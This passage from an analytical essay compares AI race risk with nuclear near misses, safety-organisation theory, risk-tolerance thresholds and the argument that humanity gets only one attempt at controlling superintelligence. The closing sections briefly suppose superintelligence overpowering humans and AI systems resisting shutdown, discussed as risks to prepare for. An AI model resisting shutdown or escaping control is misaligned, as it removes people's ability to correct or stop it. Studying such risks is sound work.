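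### Near misses with nuclear weapons

The best evidence of how long rivals can manage a catastrophic risk comes from nuclear weapons. In *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the British think tank Chatham House, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) describe 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which they believe somebody came close to using a nuclear weapon.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without him (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, 2015). Within minutes, officials checked satellites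 and radars, which showed no attack, and called off the alert (PBS, *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*).

The following summer, one faulty component caused three false alarms in two weeks. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter, reports that the second alarm, on 3 June, lasted about half an hour. Technicians then changed the computer program to recognise the error if it recurred. When a similar error occurred three days later, the new program did not immediately identify it.

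During one of these scares, a general telephoned Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in the middle of the night to report 220 incoming missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to tell the president when he learned in a third call that no other warning system had detected the missiles. Lewis and colleagues date this to June 1980, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* places it in November 1979.

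In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was covering another man's shift. His orders were to report an attack at once to his superiors, who would have had eight to ten minutes to retaliate. Petrov thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and the system could not detect their trails. He reported a false alarm. He later suggested that the satellite had mistaken reflected sunlight for launches.

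### Normal accidents or reliable organisations

Scholars disagree about whether such incidents show that the safeguards failed or worked. Charles Perrow developed his theory of inevitable accidents, which Jackson applies to AI, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He concluded that people should not build complex, tightly coupled systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

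Sagan extended the theory to nuclear weapons. *Limits of safety*, a summary of his research, gives three reasons why the organisations in charge of them can never be fully safe. Extra safety devices in a complex organisation often create hidden ways for several devices to fail together. When one part of a tightly coupled system fails, others quickly follow. People with their own interests to protect do not learn as much as they should from accidents. The error of June 1980 fits his account well, since technicians had added a safeguard against exactly that error and it did not work immediately.

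High-reliability theorists reply that some organisations do very dangerous work with few accidents, and that others can copy them. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the practices they recommend, including independent backups, constant training, learning from near misses, and letting the people closest to a problem act on it. The alarm of 1979 supports this view, because independent sensors exposed the mistake before anyone fired. Petrov's case partly supports both sides. The person closest to the problem made a good decision, but he departed from the expected procedure, and another officer on the same shift might have followed it.

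Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) criticise both schools in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. High-reliability theorists studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers in peacetime, where safety was the main purpose, the staff understood the technology almost completely, and planes could wait. The designers of air traffic control had also deliberately kept its parts separate, with planes flying far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before they collide.

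NASA's space shuttle, by contrast, had more than 3,000 waivers that let it fly with unresolved problems in its most critical parts. Before the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, managers said safety came first, but staff received screensavers that counted down to a space station deadline. An AI company racing to finish a system that nobody fully understands is much more like NASA than like an airport control tower, so copying the tower's habits alone is unlikely to make it safe.

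Dulac and colleagues also find Perrow too pessimistic, because he considers only one remedy, adding backups. Engineers can often remove a hazard or loosen the connections between parts instead, which makes a system simpler. In an AI race, governments could keep AI agents off the networks that control weapons, or agree on procedures that give leaders hours instead of minutes to interpret an alarm. They could take either measure without predicting which accident will happen.

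### What decades without nuclear war prove

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the risk had been 5% every year, the chance of getting through the following 81 years without such use would have been under 2%, so the record is good evidence against a constant risk that high. But if the risk had been 1%, the chance would have been 44%, and if it had been 0.1%, about 92%. Someone who first thought 1% and 0.1% equally likely should now favour the lower figure by only about two to one, even though the two risks are very different over 50 years, as the table above shows.

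This calculation treats every year alike, although the risk was surely higher in 1962 than in 1992. It also overlooks survivorship bias. If a war had killed everybody, nobody would be left to count the years, so anyone who does count them will find no such war, however high the risk was.

Near misses add some information about the risk. Andrew Bennett, a political scientist, notes that the known cases are a biased and incomplete set because governments keep others secret, but argues that a fuller list could help establish a lower limit for the risk. The estimate depends most on how close each case came to nuclear use. The chance that at least one of the 13 incidents described by Lewis and colleagues would end in nuclear use was 75% if each had a 10% chance of doing so, but only 12% if each had a 1% chance.

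Lewis and colleagues believe that the world has been lucky and that people sometimes prevented disaster by disobeying orders. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the Brink”—Really?*, disagrees. He examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents, and found that with rare exceptions the people in charge were careful, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". His reading fits how officials in 1979 and 1980 checked the warnings before acting on them. It is less reassuring about an AI race, in which software might decide whether to act on a warning too fast for anyone to check.

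In a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan wrote that the American military controlled its weapons "with less success than we knew" but with more success than anyone should reasonably have expected.

### Deciding what is tolerable

Somebody has to decide when the remaining risk is low enough. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates dangerous workplaces, divides risks into three bands. As a rule, it does not tolerate a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. Below about 1 in a million, it asks for little more than ordinary care. Between these limits, a company must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than its benefit.

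Suppose a safeguard would save one life on average while a factory operates. If the regulator values saving a life at £2 million and expects the company to spend up to three times that, the company must install the safeguard if it costs £5 million but need not if it costs £7 million. The regulator can revise these figures after an accident.

The US military tried to set similar limits for its own nuclear weapons. Lewis and colleagues report that in 1955 the Army compared an accidental explosion with the earthquakes and other natural disasters of the previous 50 years. It decided that an acceptable chance of such an explosion in the United States was 1 in 100,000 per year for a hydrogen bomb, and 1 in 125 for a less powerful atomic bomb. If the second figure was also yearly, it implied about a one in three chance of an explosion within 50 years.

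Two years later, another military body proposed that each hydrogen bomb should have less than a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding by accident during its ten-year life. An arsenal of 10,000 such bombs would carry a total risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times what the Army had allowed, even though the limit for each bomb looks much stricter. Similarly, a limit for each AI model would let the total risk rise if the number of models kept growing.

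These methods work less well when a harm is irreversible. Suppose each of eight billion people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from some hazard in a given year. If the deaths are independent, about 800,000 people die and humanity continues. If everybody dies together or not at all, each person's risk and the average number of deaths are the same, but humanity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going extinct that year. A limit on individual risk applies equally to both cases. Regulators often set stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once, but they still assume that someone will survive to compensate the victims and improve the rules.

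Consent is a further difficulty. Regulators tolerate more risk for factory workers than for the public, partly because workers are paid to take it and can look for another job. Most people whom an AI catastrophe would kill have no vote in the countries that build AI and may get little from it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that most of the people whom extinction would affect belong to future generations, whom political systems represent badly. By the regulators' reasoning, all these people should face less risk than a factory's neighbours. But in a race, the officials and executives who choose the level of risk also gain the most from winning, so they are likely to accept too much.

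Engineers can estimate how much risk a safeguard removes, but how much should remain is a moral and political question. Dulac and colleagues cite the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who called questions like this "trans-scientific". With AI, even the engineers' estimates are weak. A regulator can't show that a system meets a limit of 1 in a million when experts disagree about whether the risk is closer to 1% or 50%.

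### Only one attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a worldwide halt, argue that people will get only one attempt at controlling superintelligence. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to overpower humans, and must then rely on the same methods with a system strong enough to do so. If the methods fail, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.

If this is right, layered defence offers little protection. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "agency risk" for the danger that someone, or perhaps an intelligent machine, will deliberately try to reach everybody. Such an enemy can anticipate survival plans and act against them, so g and e in their formula would be close to 100%. If prevention fails 10% of the time, and response and resilience each fail 90% of the time, the chance of extinction is 8.1% instead of 0.1%. Under their spending rule, nearly all the money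 should go to prevention.

Yudkowsky and Soares can also argue that the risk accumulates over the years. As long as someone may build an uncontrollable superintelligence in any given year, export controls and threats of sabotage only postpone the disaster.

Defenders of risk management can accept much of this and reply that postponement is valuable, because researchers may find a lasting solution in the meantime. If r is the yearly chance of disaster and s is the yearly chance of a solution that ends the danger, and a disaster comes first if both would fall in the same year, then:

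chance that disaster comes first = r / (r + s − rs)

If r is 2% and s is 5%, disaster comes first 29% of the time. If management halves r to 1%, this falls to 17%. If nobody is working on a solution, s is zero and disaster is certain in the end, however small r is.

The reply is weaker if the measures that delay danger also delay the solution. Some developers say they need the most advanced models to do useful safety research. If a slowdown halved both r and s, disaster would still come first 29% of the time, though it would come later and people alive today would gain some years. A slowdown improves humanity's chances only if it slows dangerous work more than safety research, for example by limiting the largest training runs while researchers continue to study existing models.

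Governments could also raise s directly. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects, which do not have to keep up with competitors, could develop safer methods that companies find too expensive. They also recommend keeping some methods in reserve, so that developers can switch if AI systems begin to resist being shut down.

Delay still leaves only one attempt, because someone must eventually decide to trust a solution. If one apparent solution in ten is wrong and people discover this only after building superintelligence, the 17% chance of disaster rises to 25%. Researchers could use part of the extra time to test a proposed solution before anyone relies on it, but a company that expects its rival to build superintelligence first has a strong incentive to skip those tests.
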